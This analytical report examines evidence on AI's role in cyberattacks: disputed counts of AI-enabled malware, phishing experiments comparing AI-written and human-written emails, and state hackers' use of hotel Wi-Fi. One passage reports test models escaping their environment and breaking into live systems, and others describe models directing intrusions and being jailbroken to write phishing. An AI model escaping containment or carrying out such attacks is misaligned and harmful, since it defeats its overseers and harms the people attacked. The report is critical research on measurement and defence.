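Kevin Beaumont called the paper "absolutely ridiculous", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). Beaumont, who monitored many of the groups, said it was untrue that they all used AI. He noted that the paper described Emotet, malware that had been defunct for years, as AI-driven. Hutchins said he burst out laughing at the title and laughed even harder at the method. Critics could not tell how the researchers had established that the attacks involved AI, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven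 ransomware gave misleading picture*.

MIT Sloan took the paper down and gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title. Michael Siegel said that the team was working on an updated version, and that the paper's main points were that the use of AI in ransomware is increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies can prepare now. Those points are reasonable, but they differ greatly from what the original title claimed. If nobody has yet found a way to measure AI's share of ransomware attacks, a figure with two decimal places was never justified, though the true share could still be large or small.

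### What cheaper code is worth to an attacker

People who think AI has already made attackers much stronger can accept nearly everything Unit 42 says about individual programs. Suppose security software misses one new malicious program in a hundred. A criminal who writes ten programs a month gets one past it about every ten months. If AI lets her write 1,000 a month, about ten get through every month, even though no program is better than before.

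That calculation assumes the software's misses are random. If the software instead catches every program that scrambles files in bulk, it will catch all 1,000 of hers, so the extra output will gain her nothing. Unit 42's argument holds only if detection works roughly this way. That is plausible for variations on one design, such as the seven versions of FunkSec, but less so if a model can also suggest different ways of doing the same harm. Google has found Russia-linked malware, used against Ukrainian organisations, in which a model had written harmless filler code to camouflage the rest. Filler may confuse software that inspects the code, but it does not change what the harmful part does.

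Ordinary malware can also be good enough, as it was against the HSE. Unit 42's figures come from organisations that pay for a leading vendor's products, which many potential victims don't buy. A criminal with cheap code can look for poorly defended victims, as Anthropic's economic argument implies.

AI can also contribute to an attack without being part of the malware. In the campaigns Anthropic describes, the models mostly ran on the attackers' side, where they chose and operated conventional tools. An analyst who recovered only those tools could correctly report that they were not new, yet miss most of what AI had contributed. Recorded Future's scale of attackers' use of AI reflects this distinction. One level covers AI built into the attack, such as to generate commands on the victim's device, and the next covers frameworks in which AI plans several steps and uses tools under human supervision.

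Experimental families have also become more capable since 2025. PROMPTSTEAL used an AI model to generate commands for fixed tasks, while PROMPTSPY can respond to whatever is on the screen and CLOSEDQUORUM uses models to select its next action. Matt Olney, Talos's director of threat intelligence, sees AI turning from a productivity tool into a working part of attacks. In TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026), he says it lets attackers run more campaigns and handle more kinds of computer.

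Some attackers have found ways to avoid depending on their own AI accounts. In 2025 Google saw attackers using QUIETVAULT in live operations. The program steals login credentials and uses AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to search for more. Raghuprasad (2026), in *NIK C2*, reported that Talos had found another AI-enabled system for controlling infected computers, this one outside a laboratory. It can fall back on its victims' OpenAI access keys, according to Mascellino (2026), in *NIK C2 Malware Can Use Victims’ OpenAI Keys for AI Queries*. OpenAI could cancel a stolen key, but that would cut off a legitimate customer, and the attacker might get another key from the next victim.

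Biasini thinks the models themselves are capable of much worse. He cites an incident in which models under test, with their safeguards deliberately relaxed, escaped the test environment and combined several real flaws to break into live systems. In his view, "the only missing ingredient is malicious intent". The incident is good evidence of what models can do, though a model in a developer's test has far more computing power and freedom than malware that has to avoid detection on a laptop.

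So far, new designs have appeared faster than known victims. According to TechSpot, Fetterman had expected a "big boom of AI-enabled malware" after LameHug. About a year later he could find only about nine named families, and some of those were researchers' proofs of concept. He has since found about 20 more samples with CAIRN, a toolkit that searches malware for traces of AI use, such as access keys and stored prompts. However, *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) defines AI-integrated malware to include programs that attack AI systems, so some of the 20 may not use a model at all. Of the five families from PROMPTFLUX to CLOSEDQUORUM, only PROMPTSTEAL is confirmed to have been used against real targets, and it is one of the oldest and simplest.

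## Why counts of AI-enabled malware disagree

Two very different counts of AI-enabled malware can both be right if they measure different things. Fetterman could name only about nine families of malware, or groups of related programs, that use a model while they run. Arctic Wolf counted 22,331 individual files with signs of AI in about a year, but most of them only looked as if a model had helped to write them.

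Other well-known counts measure different things. Unit 42 searched customers' devices for its 405 samples and found 12. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts banned by Anthropic and found that 560 had sought help with malware. According to CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026), attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose 89% in a year. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) examined the techniques that attackers asked a model about and assessed how unusual they were.

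| Source | Figure | Out of | Period | What got counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42 | 12 samples on devices | 405 samples | December 2024 to June 2025 | Files with AI in their function, delivery or branding |
| Arctic Wolf | 22,331 files | No total given | February 2025 to February 2026 | Files in malware repositories that matched rules for signs of AI |
| Guru and colleagues | 560 accounts seeking help with malware | 832 accounts | March 2025 to March 2026 | Banned Claude accounts with enough detail to classify |
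| CrowdStrike | 89% rise in attacks | No total given | 2025 against 2024 | Attacks by adversaries that CrowdStrike calls AI-enabled |
| Verizon | Under 2.5% rare techniques | 9,897 observations | March 2025 to February 2026 | Activity of 793 banned Claude accounts |

### Twelve samples out of 405

Unit 42 saw 12 of the 405 files in its collection, or 3.0%, on its customers' devices. This figure could easily be mistaken for the share of attacks that involve AI, but it depends on what is in the collection. Unit 42 built the collection from its parent company's malware-analysis service, published research and VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for checking. If researchers uploaded another 405 demonstrations and no customer ever met one, the figure would fall to 1.5% with no change in what attackers were doing. To find AI's share of attacks, Unit 42 would have to divide by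 all the malware on its customers' devices, and it doesn't give that total.

Most of the other 393 samples were proofs of concept, files that security teams had used to test their own defences, or ordinary malware with an AI name. Some of the ransomware demanded payment to a Bitcoin address from which nobody can withdraw money, so its author can't have expected a ransom. Unit 42's study is most useful as a warning against treating the contents of public repositories as a record of attacks.

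Samples are also an awkward unit to count, because analysts tell them apart by a fingerprint calculated from the file's contents, and changing a single character makes a new sample. Eight of the twelve were versions of the FunkSec ransomware. (Unit 42 gives the number as seven in its text but lists eight, and only eight brings the total to twelve.) One other sample, the fake recipe application, reached more than 50 organisations. The same data can therefore be counted as twelve samples, five families or more than 50 affected organisations.

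FunkSec is the only one of the five families for which Unit 42 cites a judgement that AI helped write the code. Unit 42 included one of the others because attackers had delivered it alongside AI-branded lures.

The device data end more than a year before Unit 42 published its findings, so any malware in the collection that appeared after the data end is counted as never having reached a customer, even if it did.

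### FunkSec's victims

Unit 42's result depends heavily on FunkSec. NCC Group (2025), a British security company, logged 574 ransomware attacks in December 2024, the most in any month since it began counting in 2021. It attributed 18% of them, about 103, to FunkSec, which had only just appeared. Check Point Research's *FunkSec* (2025) reports that the group claimed more than 85 victims, but Check Point doubted many of the claims. Some of the data FunkSec published had come from older leaks by political hackers, and Check Point thought the group mainly wanted attention.

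The group may not have been locking files for most of that month. Zezula (2025), in *Decrypted*, dates the first victims to 4 December and the first known sample of the ransomware to 31 December. He assumes the gang began by stealing data and added the ransomware later. Zezula, a researcher at the company that makes Avast antivirus, also found the samples "mostly fail to work". He counted 113 victims on the group's website, the last in March 2025. Avast has since released a free tool for unlocking victims' files.

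Eight of the samples Unit 42 found on real devices, two-thirds of the total, came from a short-lived ransomware family that seldom worked. Unit 42 could find them because other researchers had already labelled them, and Check Point had published the fingerprints of all eight in January 2025.

### How analysts decide that a model wrote the code

The evidence that AI helped write FunkSec's code is unusually good. Check Point noticed that the comments in the group's scripts were in perfect English, while its members wrote very basic English elsewhere. Kaspersky found generic placeholder comments and commands for different operating systems that did not fit together. CrowdStrike found encryption flaws that FunkSec's ransomware shared with another strain, and traced them to templates generated by WormGPT. Sergey Shykevich, who leads threat intelligence at Check Point, told Raconteur that the ransomware's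 author had admitted to the company's researchers that he used generative AI. How much the AI did is less clear. The group put AI's contribution at about 20% of operations, but it also recycled old leaks, so its estimate may not be reliable.

Analysts usually have only the code. In *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope*, Zorz (2026) interviewed Lindsay Kaye, head of threat intelligence at the anti-fraud company HUMAN Security. In a script, Kaye looks for a neatly formatted comment on every function, sometimes with emoji, because malware authors don't normally write like that. Compiling a program removes its comments, but its log messages may remain, and they look suspicious if they are all alike and perfectly spelled.

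Such clues can lead analysts to attribute a person's work to a model. Some people write tidy code, and malware authors have long copied examples from the internet, which leave the same placeholder names whether a person or a model copied them. Analysts can also miss a model's work once somebody has compiled or disguised the code. Kaye has never taken apart malware written entirely by AI in her current job, as far as she knows, but she might not have recognised it.

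These errors can distort a count even when the total looks right. Suppose a repository receives a million scripts, of which models wrote 20,000. A detection rule flags half of the AI-written scripts and 1% of those written by people, which gives 10,000 correct flags and 9,800 false ones. The total of 19,800 is close to the true number only because, by chance, the false flags nearly offset the AI-written scripts the rule missed. If the number of AI-written scripts then doubles to 40,000 out of a million, the rule flags 29,600, and an analyst reports a rise of about 50% when the real rise was 100%.

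Arctic Wolf flagged 22,331 files by searching several malware repositories with rules that match any file containing certain patterns. Two rules for emoji in code produced 39% of the matches. The company gives no error rates. Its analysts examined 92 of the files by hand, but they chose those for variety, so the results can't be applied to the other 22,000. Arctic Wolf also doesn't say how many files it searched, so readers can't calculate what share it flagged.

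Signature-based antivirus products had detected nothing in 39% of the files when Arctic Wolf collected them. Arctic Wolf took this as a sign that much of the malware was new in structure. That may be so, but some of the files could also be harmless scripts that the products correctly did not flag.

A stored access key for a model provider is better evidence, because a program has little use for one unless it contacts a model. About 7% of the files, or roughly 1,560, contained such keys. That is still far more than nine, the number of families, though a single family can include hundreds of files. Arctic Wolf also found that programs often used models at run time only for primitive tasks, such as making up names or messages.

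The monthly figures are also hard to interpret. Arctic Wolf describes a sudden change soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and Arctic Wolf's count of submissions rose from 155 in February to 1,441 in March. But a year-long search that began in late February would produce the same jump, because it would cover only the last days of that month. After March, the count varied between about 1,300 and 2,500 a month without steady growth.

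### Anthropic's banned accounts and their risk scores

Anthropic based its count on users' requests, so it didn't have to infer AI's role from code. Of the 832 accounts it analysed, 560 (67%) sought help with malware. But Guru and colleagues included only banned accounts with enough detail to classify, which left out users whose requests were too vague. The analysis also leaves out people Anthropic never caught and users of other companies' models.

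Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds together three numbers:

- **Threat (up to 35 points):** how clear the user's bad intentions were, how skilled the user seemed and what the user did to avoid detection.
- **Vulnerability (up to 35 points):** how much the model could help with the harm, and how easily the user could automate it through the chosen interface.
- **Impact (up to 30 points):** the actual or potential consequences.

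Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply such numbers. A user who has built working malware but has no known victim might score 30 × 30 × 0, which is zero. Adding them instead gives 60, so the user stands out before anyone is harmed. The tradeoff, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge, is that the score measures how concerning a case is but does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues see this as a sign that AI is making sophisticated attacks easier. They point out that users asked more often for help with work inside a victim's network, such as listing its accounts, and less often for help with building tools. They also accept that better detection may have contributed. If Anthropic's investigators became better at spotting serious attackers, the share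 would have risen without any change in the attackers.

The rise is also less dramatic than it sounds. Two-thirds of the accounts scored below the medium-risk threshold in the first half of the year, and 44% did in the second. The threshold is therefore near the middle of the scores, where many accounts cluster, so a modest general increase can move many of them above it. Verizon reports that under 1% of the accounts it studied were at high or critical risk. The typical account also used Claude for the same number of techniques, 16, in both halves of the year.

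Anthropic designed the scale, and Claude graded the users' technical skill. When Guru and colleagues removed that grade from the score, the accounts stayed in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 would mean no change. The ranking therefore depends little on Claude's grades, but an outsider would still need to test whether accounts with high scores go on to do more damage.

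### What Verizon adds

Verizon's findings on AI come from the same source as Anthropic's. Anthropic supplied Verizon with eleven months of data and later extended the data to twelve months for its own analysis. The two sets of findings are therefore not independent evidence of the same trend.

Verizon measures the novelty of the techniques that attackers asked Claude about by how many known malicious programs and hacking tools already use them, as listed in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one or none. This supports Unit 42's view that AI-written malware mostly does what other malware does.

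However, the catalogue covers only techniques that have already been described, and it has no entry for an AI agent that combines them by itself. GTG-1002, the suspected Chinese state group that used Claude Code for espionage, had the maximum risk score of 100. But it used 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many. Anthropic has been discussing with MITRE how to add this kind of behaviour to the catalogue.

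Verizon also has its own records of more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, which show that attackers' requests may reveal little about results. Phishing made up 44% of the methods of getting into a network that attackers sought Claude's help with, but it started 16% of breaches, the same share as the year before.

### The 89% rise

CrowdStrike's figure covers attacks by adversaries who use AI, whether or not they used it in the attack. If a gang carried out 100 attacks in 2024 and 189 in 2025, and used a chatbot to translate one email each year, its attacks would have risen by 89% but its use of AI would not have risen. The withdrawn MIT Sloan paper made a similar error by counting every LockBit incident as AI-driven.

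Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly in the Last Year, Warns CrowdStrike* reported the 89% as a near doubling of "AI-enabled cyber-attacks". The magazine is hardly to blame, since CrowdStrike's press release (2026) included the line "AI-enabled attacks surge 89%".

CrowdStrike's press release and executive summary do not give the number of attacks or define an AI-enabled adversary. One busy group could account for much of the rise. For example, Famous Chollima, a North Korean group that CrowdStrike lists as using AI, doubled its activity in 2025. CrowdStrike also does not give the change in attacks by groups that did not use AI. If those attacks rose by 80%, AI would explain very little of the increase.

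In 2025, 82% of CrowdStrike's detections involved no malware, as intruders often logged in with valid accounts and used software the victim already trusted. Unit 42 and Arctic Wolf counted files, so their counts could not include any use of AI in such intrusions.

IBM counts breaches instead. According to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026), IBM found that attackers had used AI in one in four breaches over the past year, 56% more than in its 2025 figures. A share of breaches is closer to what most people want to know, but it includes impersonation with faked voices or video as well as malware, and someone still has to judge whether attackers used AI in each breach.

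### A count that could settle the matter

A better count would start with a random sample of all attacks, whether or not AI was suspected. Verizon already receives incident data from almost a hundred contributors, including investigators, insurers and police, and converts it to a common format. For each sampled attack, investigators could record whether AI wrote the code, wrote the lure, ran inside the malware or directed the intrusion. They would also need to record how strong the evidence was and answer "unknown" when they could not tell. Model providers could then search their logs for the same attacks, which might reveal AI use that left no trace in the code.

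Researchers need to test the detection rules separately on a set of scripts known to include both human-written and model-written ones. Once they know how often a rule flags human-written scripts and how often it misses model-written ones, they can correct its totals. In the example of the million scripts, an analyst who knew both error rates could use the 29,600 matches to calculate the true figure of 40,000.

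That would establish how common AI-enabled malware is, but measuring uplift also requires a comparison. CrowdStrike tracks 281 named adversaries and could compare those that adopted AI with similar groups that did not. The comparison would need to start before any of them adopted it, because ambitious groups may be both quicker to try AI and more likely to grow without it. If the two sets of groups grew at the same rate before adoption and the AI users grew faster afterwards, that would be good evidence that AI had made them stronger.

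## Whether AI makes deceptive messages more effective

Phishing is easier to study than most parts of an attack. Researchers can send messages written with and without AI to randomly chosen people and compare how many click, whereas counts of malware offer no such comparison. Brundage and colleagues argued in 2018 that AI could ease the tradeoff between the scale and effectiveness of attacks by tailoring messages well at low cost.

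The experiments so far support much of that argument. AI-tailored emails get more clicks than generic ones and cost a few cents each. It is less certain that they work as well as emails written by a skilled person.

### An experiment on 7,741 university staff

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues ran the most informative test, reported in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (USENIX Security 2026). They sent harmless phishing emails, with links to a page of advice, to 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany as part of the university's regular security training. Generic emails drew clicks from 3.9% of recipients, emails tailored by AI from 10.0%, and emails tailored by a researcher by hand from 24.2%.

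AI did not visibly change the click rate for generic emails. Of the recipients, 3.7% clicked in the AI-written email and 4.1% in the human-written one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Earlier field experiments reviewed by Czybik and colleagues, with roughly 9,000 to 37,000 participants, also found that generic AI-written emails could match human ones. A criminal who can already write a passable generic email therefore seems to gain little from a model beyond saving time. One who writes badly in the victim's language might gain more, but the experiment could not test that because the university's human-written email was competently written.

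For tailored emails, the paper's headline figure is a click rate 2.74 times as high as for generic ones. That figure comes from dividing the rate for all tailored emails (354 clicks from 3,276 delivered, or 10.8%) by the rate for all generic ones (144 from 3,653, or 3.9%). The tailored total includes the 24 people who clicked on emails written by hand. Without them, AI's rate is 330 out of 3,177, or 10.4%, and the ratio falls to about 2.6. (The published 10.0% divides the same 330 clicks by all 3,310 emails sent, including those that never arrived.)

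A bigger problem is that tailored emails went only to employees with public information online, while most of the generic ones went to employees without any. Employees with public information were more likely to click on generic emails, at 5.9% against 3.6%. However, the researchers had randomly assigned some employees with public information to receive generic emails. Among employees with such information, AI tailoring raised the click rate from 5.9% (32 of 547) to 10.4%, a ratio of about 1.8. Because the generic figure is based on only 32 clicks, the 95% confidence interval for that ratio is wide, from about 1.2 to 2.5. AI tailoring very probably increased clicks, but the evidence that it nearly tripled them is weak.

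Even the figure of 1.8 may overstate the AI's advantage, because the human-written generic email resembled ones the university had used in earlier training and some staff may have recognised it. In two similar campaigns in 2024, 5.3% and 7.0% of recipients clicked.

Surprisingly, the people with the most public information were the hardest to deceive. Only 6.3% of them clicked on an AI-tailored email, barely more than the 5.5% who clicked on a generic one. Among people with less information online, about 12% clicked on the tailored emails. Czybik and colleagues think the emails to the first group were less specific, but people with large public profiles may also be more used to unsolicited invitations.

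One senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote the hand-tailored emails, spending seven minutes on each. The 99 that were delivered drew 24 clicks. The confidence interval for that rate runs from about 17% to 34%, so even its lower end is well above the AI's rate. But the AI was much faster, taking about 45 seconds per email on a single graphics processor. At those speeds and click rates, the researcher would get about 16 clicks in an eight-hour day and the AI about 190 in 24 hours.

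### Whether AI matches human experts

*Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, reports a smaller experiment with a more alarming result, in which AI performed "on par" with human experts. The researchers randomly divided 101 volunteers, recruited around universities, into four groups. The click rate was 12% for a generic email adapted from real spam, 54% for an email by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails and 56% for AI emails that a person had checked.

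The groups were too small to support that. The percentages correspond to 3 of 26 people for the spam, 13 of 24 for the experts, 14 of 26 for the automated emails and 14 of 25 for the checked ones. The AI's rate was 0.3 percentage points below the experts'. The standard error of that difference is

√(0.538 × 0.462 / 26 + 0.542 × 0.458 / 24) ≈ 0.141,

or 14.1 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about −28 to +27 points. The AI could have been far worse than the experts or far better, and an experiment of this size could easily have produced the same tie. Narrowing the interval to 10 points each way would take about 190 people per group. The AI's lead over ordinary spam is much better supported. It was 42 points, with an interval from about 20 to 65.

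The human side of the comparison was also weak. The experts wrote one email for their whole group, whereas the AI wrote a different one for each person. A formatting mistake made the link much longer than intended in 11 of the 24 expert emails. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with 5 of the other 13. The mistake may have made no difference, but with so few people, a few clicks determine whether the experts appear to do better or worse than the AI.

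| Type of email | Czybik and colleagues | Heiding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 144 of 3,653 (3.9%) | 3 of 26 (12%) |
| AI-tailored, fully automated | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | 14 of 26 (54%) |
| Written by human experts | 24 of 99 (24%), individually tailored | 13 of 24 (54%), one email for the group |

Every click rate is higher in the smaller experiment, probably because of who took part and what they expected. The Braunschweig staff knew that phishing training was under way and had been told to delete anything suspicious. Some may have been on holiday or no longer used their accounts. The volunteers in the smaller experiment were expecting emails, because they had signed up, for a $5 gift card or donation, to receive what the researchers called targeted marketing emails. They had also told the researchers their field of work.

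The AI's rate differs by a factor of five between the experiments, compared with three for the generic emails and two for the human experts. Better models may be part of the reason, since Heiding and colleagues used leading commercial models from 2024, while the Braunschweig experiment used small open-weight ones. But the human experts' tasks also differed between the experiments, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the model. Neither 10% nor 54% is a good prediction for ordinary employees who have not been warned and have not volunteered for a study. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) found that 12 of 108 older volunteers clicked on at least one AI-written email, but it had no comparison group.

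Hoxhunt, a company that trains staff with simulated phishing, has compared AI with its own human specialists three times. According to Hoxhunt's *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* (2025), the results were:

| Date | AI click rate | Human click rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.9% | 4.2% |
| November 2024 | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| March 2025 | 2.78% | 2.25% |

Hoxhunt describes this as a 55% improvement in AI relative to people. But Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Hoxhunt’s research on AI-powered phishing versus human-written phishing* (2025) points out that the AI never regained its 2023 click rate, while the human rate nearly halved. Over the whole period, then, AI overtook people because human-written emails became less effective. Hoxhunt also switched from a chatbot to a purpose-built agent after 2023, and acknowledges that the earlier figures are not directly comparable.

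The last two rounds are better evidence. Hoxhunt sent 70,000 AI-created emails in each, and the AI's click rate rose by about a third while the human rate hardly changed. A rise that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the AI's lead in March 2025 was about five clicks per thousand emails, and its total included some emails that people wrote and the AI then revised. Hoxhunt also sells the agent to customers.

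People wrote a more effective phishing email than AI did in IBM's 2023 test on more than 800 employees of a healthcare organisation. People also did better than AI in Hoxhunt's round that year. SecurityWeek's *AI Now Outsmarts Humans in Spear Phishing, Analysis Shows* gives IBM's click rates as 14% for the human-written email and 11% for the AI-written one, a gap small enough that chance might explain it.

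### What people say about AI-written emails

Surveys can examine messages too intrusive to send to real inboxes, such as ones that mention a colleague by name. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed AI-written phishing emails to 180 American workers and collected 1,436 ratings. The least personal emails mentioned only the worker's workplace, while the most personal also drew on their job, a colleague and a shared project. From the least to the most personal emails, the average convincingness rating rose from 56.6 to 64.3 out of 100, and the share of responses in which people said they would open the link rose from 31.9% to 43.0%.

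The participants knew the emails were simulated phishing, and they risked nothing by saying they would click. The result is therefore better evidence of the effect of personal detail than of how many people would fall for such emails. The survey included no human-written emails, so it also provides little evidence of AI's advantage over people. Details that were wrong or out of place made participants more suspicious. One dismissed an email about lesson plans because their job didn't involve any.

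Among people who would not click, personal detail also lowered the share who would report the email from 37% to 28% and raised the share who would just delete it from 14% to 20%. If people behave this way at work, a tailored email may do extra harm even when its recipient avoids it, because a security team cannot warn others about an email that no one reports.

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) compared AI-written phishing emails with real phishing. Its 70 participants rated the AI-written emails 2.75 out of 5 for suspiciousness and the real phishing 4.44. They rated the AI-written emails slightly less suspicious than a set of genuine business emails, which averaged about 3.

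However, the real phishing emails came from a database of reported emails. It would not include emails that fooled everyone who received them, so the human-written examples were probably easier to recognise than the average attack. The participants also saw screenshots of emails aimed at other people, so they could judge whether an email looked plausible but not whether its personal details were true, which the intended victim would notice.

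### From a click to a stolen password

All the experiments on real inboxes measured an email's success by whether somebody clicked its link. After a click, an attacker usually gets a password only if the victim also types it into a fake page, and usually infects a device only if the victim opens or installs something and the device's defences fail to stop it.

Across 1,300 simulated campaigns, NCC Group captured passwords or other login details about half as often as clicks, and about a third as often in some sectors. Those campaigns did not test AI, and the proportion might differ for AI-tailored emails. The few Braunschweig employees who answered a survey after clicking on such an email gave curiosity as their strongest motive, and someone who clicks out of curiosity may still refuse to enter a password.

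How much a better email helps an attacker also depends on how many people receive it. If an attacker sends ten emails and recipients decide independently, the Braunschweig rates imply a 33% chance of at least one click for generic emails, 65% for AI-tailored ones and 94% for hand-tailored ones. With 100 emails, even generic ones have a 98% chance. An attacker who needs only one click and can email everyone at a large organisation therefore has little need for AI.

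AI tailoring raises the chance of at least one infection more at a well-defended organisation than at one where almost any click succeeds. If defences stop 99 of every 100 clicks from leading to an infection, a thousand generic emails have about a 32% chance of causing at least one, while a thousand AI-tailored emails have about a 63% chance.

AI-tailored emails cost little on any estimate. Czybik and colleagues put the cost at about 3 cents each, but their paper gives two conflicting totals, $150 for 3,310 emails (4.5 cents each) and $120 for 4,010 (3 cents each). Only the second is broken down, into about $100 for computing and $20 for searches. Either way, a click costs between 30 and 45 cents, not counting the labour of building the system. The researcher's seven minutes would cost about $17 a click at the average American wage of $34.55 an hour, or about $1.10 at $2.25 an hour, the global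 average that Heiding and colleagues use. The saving over cheap labour is therefore modest, although someone that good at deception could probably earn more than the average wage.

Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation can make phishing up to 50 times as profitable. Their AI emails cost about 4 cents each in model fees, and they value the work of building the system at $16,120. They assume a successful attack brings in $136. They found no credible figure for how often a click leads to a payment, so they borrowed rates from legitimate online marketing, with a middle value of 2.35%. At a 54% click rate, each email would earn about $1.72 and cost about 9 cents, including a minute of the attacker's time at the global average wage. The attacker would recover the cost of building the system after 9,878 targets.

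That result depends heavily on the 54%, which came from 26 volunteers. At the 10% click rate in Braunschweig, each email would earn 32 cents, and the attacker would need about 69,000 targets to break even. At the lowest marketing rate, 0.6%, the attacker would lose money on every email. AI may well make phishing more profitable, but estimating by how much requires knowing what a click is worth to a criminal.

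### How much real phishing AI writes

Estimates of AI's share of real phishing range from under 1% to more than 80%. The security company Hoxhunt found that AI had written between 0.7% and 4.7% of the phishing emails that got past filters in 2024, and it cites a figure of 12% from Mimecast, another security company. *SoK*, a review of research on AI-written phishing (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), cites an industry estimate that 82.6% of phishing emails showed signs of AI.

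The figures disagree partly because they cover different emails. Hoxhunt counted emails that had passed a filter, and it presumes that Mimecast's figure covers emails that a filter had caught. "Signs of AI" is also a looser standard than AI authorship, since it could include a human-written email that a model had translated or corrected. Osterman Research notes that ordinary people now also use AI to improve their emails. Polished writing is therefore becoming a less reliable sign of who or what wrote an email.

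The share of phishing emails that are AI-assisted may also have changed quickly. Expert Insights' *AI-Generated Phishing Surges As Attackers Shift Tactics, Hoxhunt Finds* says that AI-assisted emails jumped to 56% of the attacks reported to Hoxhunt in December 2025, then declined slightly in early 2026. Hoxhunt has a large dataset, which Baker and Cartier's *2026 Phishing Trends Report* describes as reports of real and simulated attacks from more than 4 million users. But a few very large campaigns, or one popular criminal service adopting AI, could produce such a jump without most phishers changing their methods.

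Most of this AI-assisted phishing probably isn't the kind that did well in the experiments. Pyry Åvist, Hoxhunt's chief technology officer, says in SecureWorld's *'Cloudy with a Chance of Skynet' Defines 2025 Email Security* that "agentic spear phishing isn't yet the new normal" and that AI is mainly improving traditional campaigns. Hoxhunt sells protection against AI phishing, so it has little reason to play the threat down. If he is right, attackers could be using AI in a large share of phishing emails without making each one much more effective, because in Braunschweig the generic AI-written email did no better than the human-written one. Verizon's finding that phishing's share of breaches had not changed is consistent with this.

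Evidence on the damage is even weaker. Chen and colleagues cite $10.3 million in reported losses from phishing involving language models in 2025. The true figure could be much higher, because victims often cannot tell whether a language model wrote the message that deceived them. The same review cites an industry report that AI-enabled phishing operations achieve click rates of up to 54%, compared with about 12% for traditional campaigns. Heiding and colleagues obtained the same numbers from two groups of 26 volunteers, so the report's claim about real criminals may come from a small experiment.

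### Voice, video and longer deceptions

All these experiments used written emails, so they do not measure how well AI deceives people in a live phone or video call. IBM's count of breaches involving AI does not separate out faked voices and video. Of the 56 studies that Chen and colleagues list, only three concern voice phishing and six concern conversations. Their review covers only text, so it includes the scripts of fraudulent calls but not the sound of cloned voices.

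Results for email may not carry over to phone calls. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, 58 of the 62 comments about the communication channel gave it as a reason for suspicion. One participant expected the company to phone about a matter like the one in the email. People who use the phone to check emails could be more vulnerable to a convincing imitation of a voice they know. Hanging up and calling back on a number they already have would protect them. But a live call also lets the target ask questions, and a wrong answer could expose the caller.

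Long conversations are another gap in the evidence. A fraudster may exchange messages with a victim for weeks before asking for anything, and AI could make it practical to do this with many victims at once. An experiment that sends one email and counts clicks cannot measure how trust builds or whether a model would eventually contradict itself.

The comparisons between AI and human writers also all used outdated models, from early 2025 or before. Czybik and colleagues reasonably regard their 10% as a lower bound on what better models could achieve. They also treat the researcher's 24.2% as an upper bound, which is harder to justify, because one person achieved it working for seven minutes at a time and a newer model could exceed it.

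## Delivery through channels that people and filters watch less

Employers filter incoming email and train staff to distrust it. They pay less attention to hotel Wi-Fi login pages and search advertisements, and in 2026 attackers used both to get malware onto people's devices. Some of these attackers also used AI, but in most cases the channel is older than language models, and AI mainly saved the attackers work. The best candidate for a new channel is AI assistants that victims had given access to their files and accounts.

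### Hotel Wi-Fi

Hotel networks usually show guests a login page, called a captive portal, before letting them online. The network intercepts the guest's first request for a web page and sends back its own page. Guests expect this interruption, so they may not be suspicious if the page also has a prompt to install an update.

Russian spies have exploited hotel Wi-Fi since early May 2026. Microsoft (2026) named the campaign CaptiveCrunch in a July report and attributes it to part of Midnight Blizzard. Anthropic found the same method in its records of GTG-20006. The attackers redirected guests' traffic so that some of them saw fake software updates or a fake security check. Guests who followed the instructions installed malware that could copy their files, record what they typed and switch on the microphone and camera. Paganini (2026) points out in *Hackers Hijack Hotel Wi-Fi to Steal Microsoft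 365 Credentials* that the attackers needed no phishing email or attachment, so email filters had nothing to inspect.

Attackers had used this channel before. In 2014 the security company Kaspersky described Darkhotel, a group that had spent years infecting business travellers by offering them fake software updates over hotel Wi-Fi. The news site CyberInsider reports that the 2026 attacks appear to reuse methods associated with APT28, another Russian state group. The blog post *Attack Techniques* (2026) describes attacks in 2025 that also used fake captive portals.

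In July Microsoft was still investigating how the attackers had got into the networks. Because many of the affected venues used similar equipment and management systems, it suspected that the attackers had reached a service the venues shared. Anthropic answered much of the question in September, reporting that the group had compromised at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels. The group had used stolen administrator credentials to redirect the traffic, and had combined guest records from hotel systems with data from guests' own devices to pick out people connected with Ukraine, including officials and drone manufacturers.

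Microsoft says AI supported "a significant portion of these operations", and it suspects from the comments in one malicious program that a model helped write it. Anthropic's logs show AI agents maintaining the group's malware and running parts of its intrusions. But attackers were stealing administrators' passwords and spies were deceiving hotel guests long before they had language models. AI's clearest contribution was outside the delivery channel itself, in work such as setting up servers and rebuilding tools that security products had detected. The two companies' accounts are not fully independent, since Microsoft thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for helping with its investigation.

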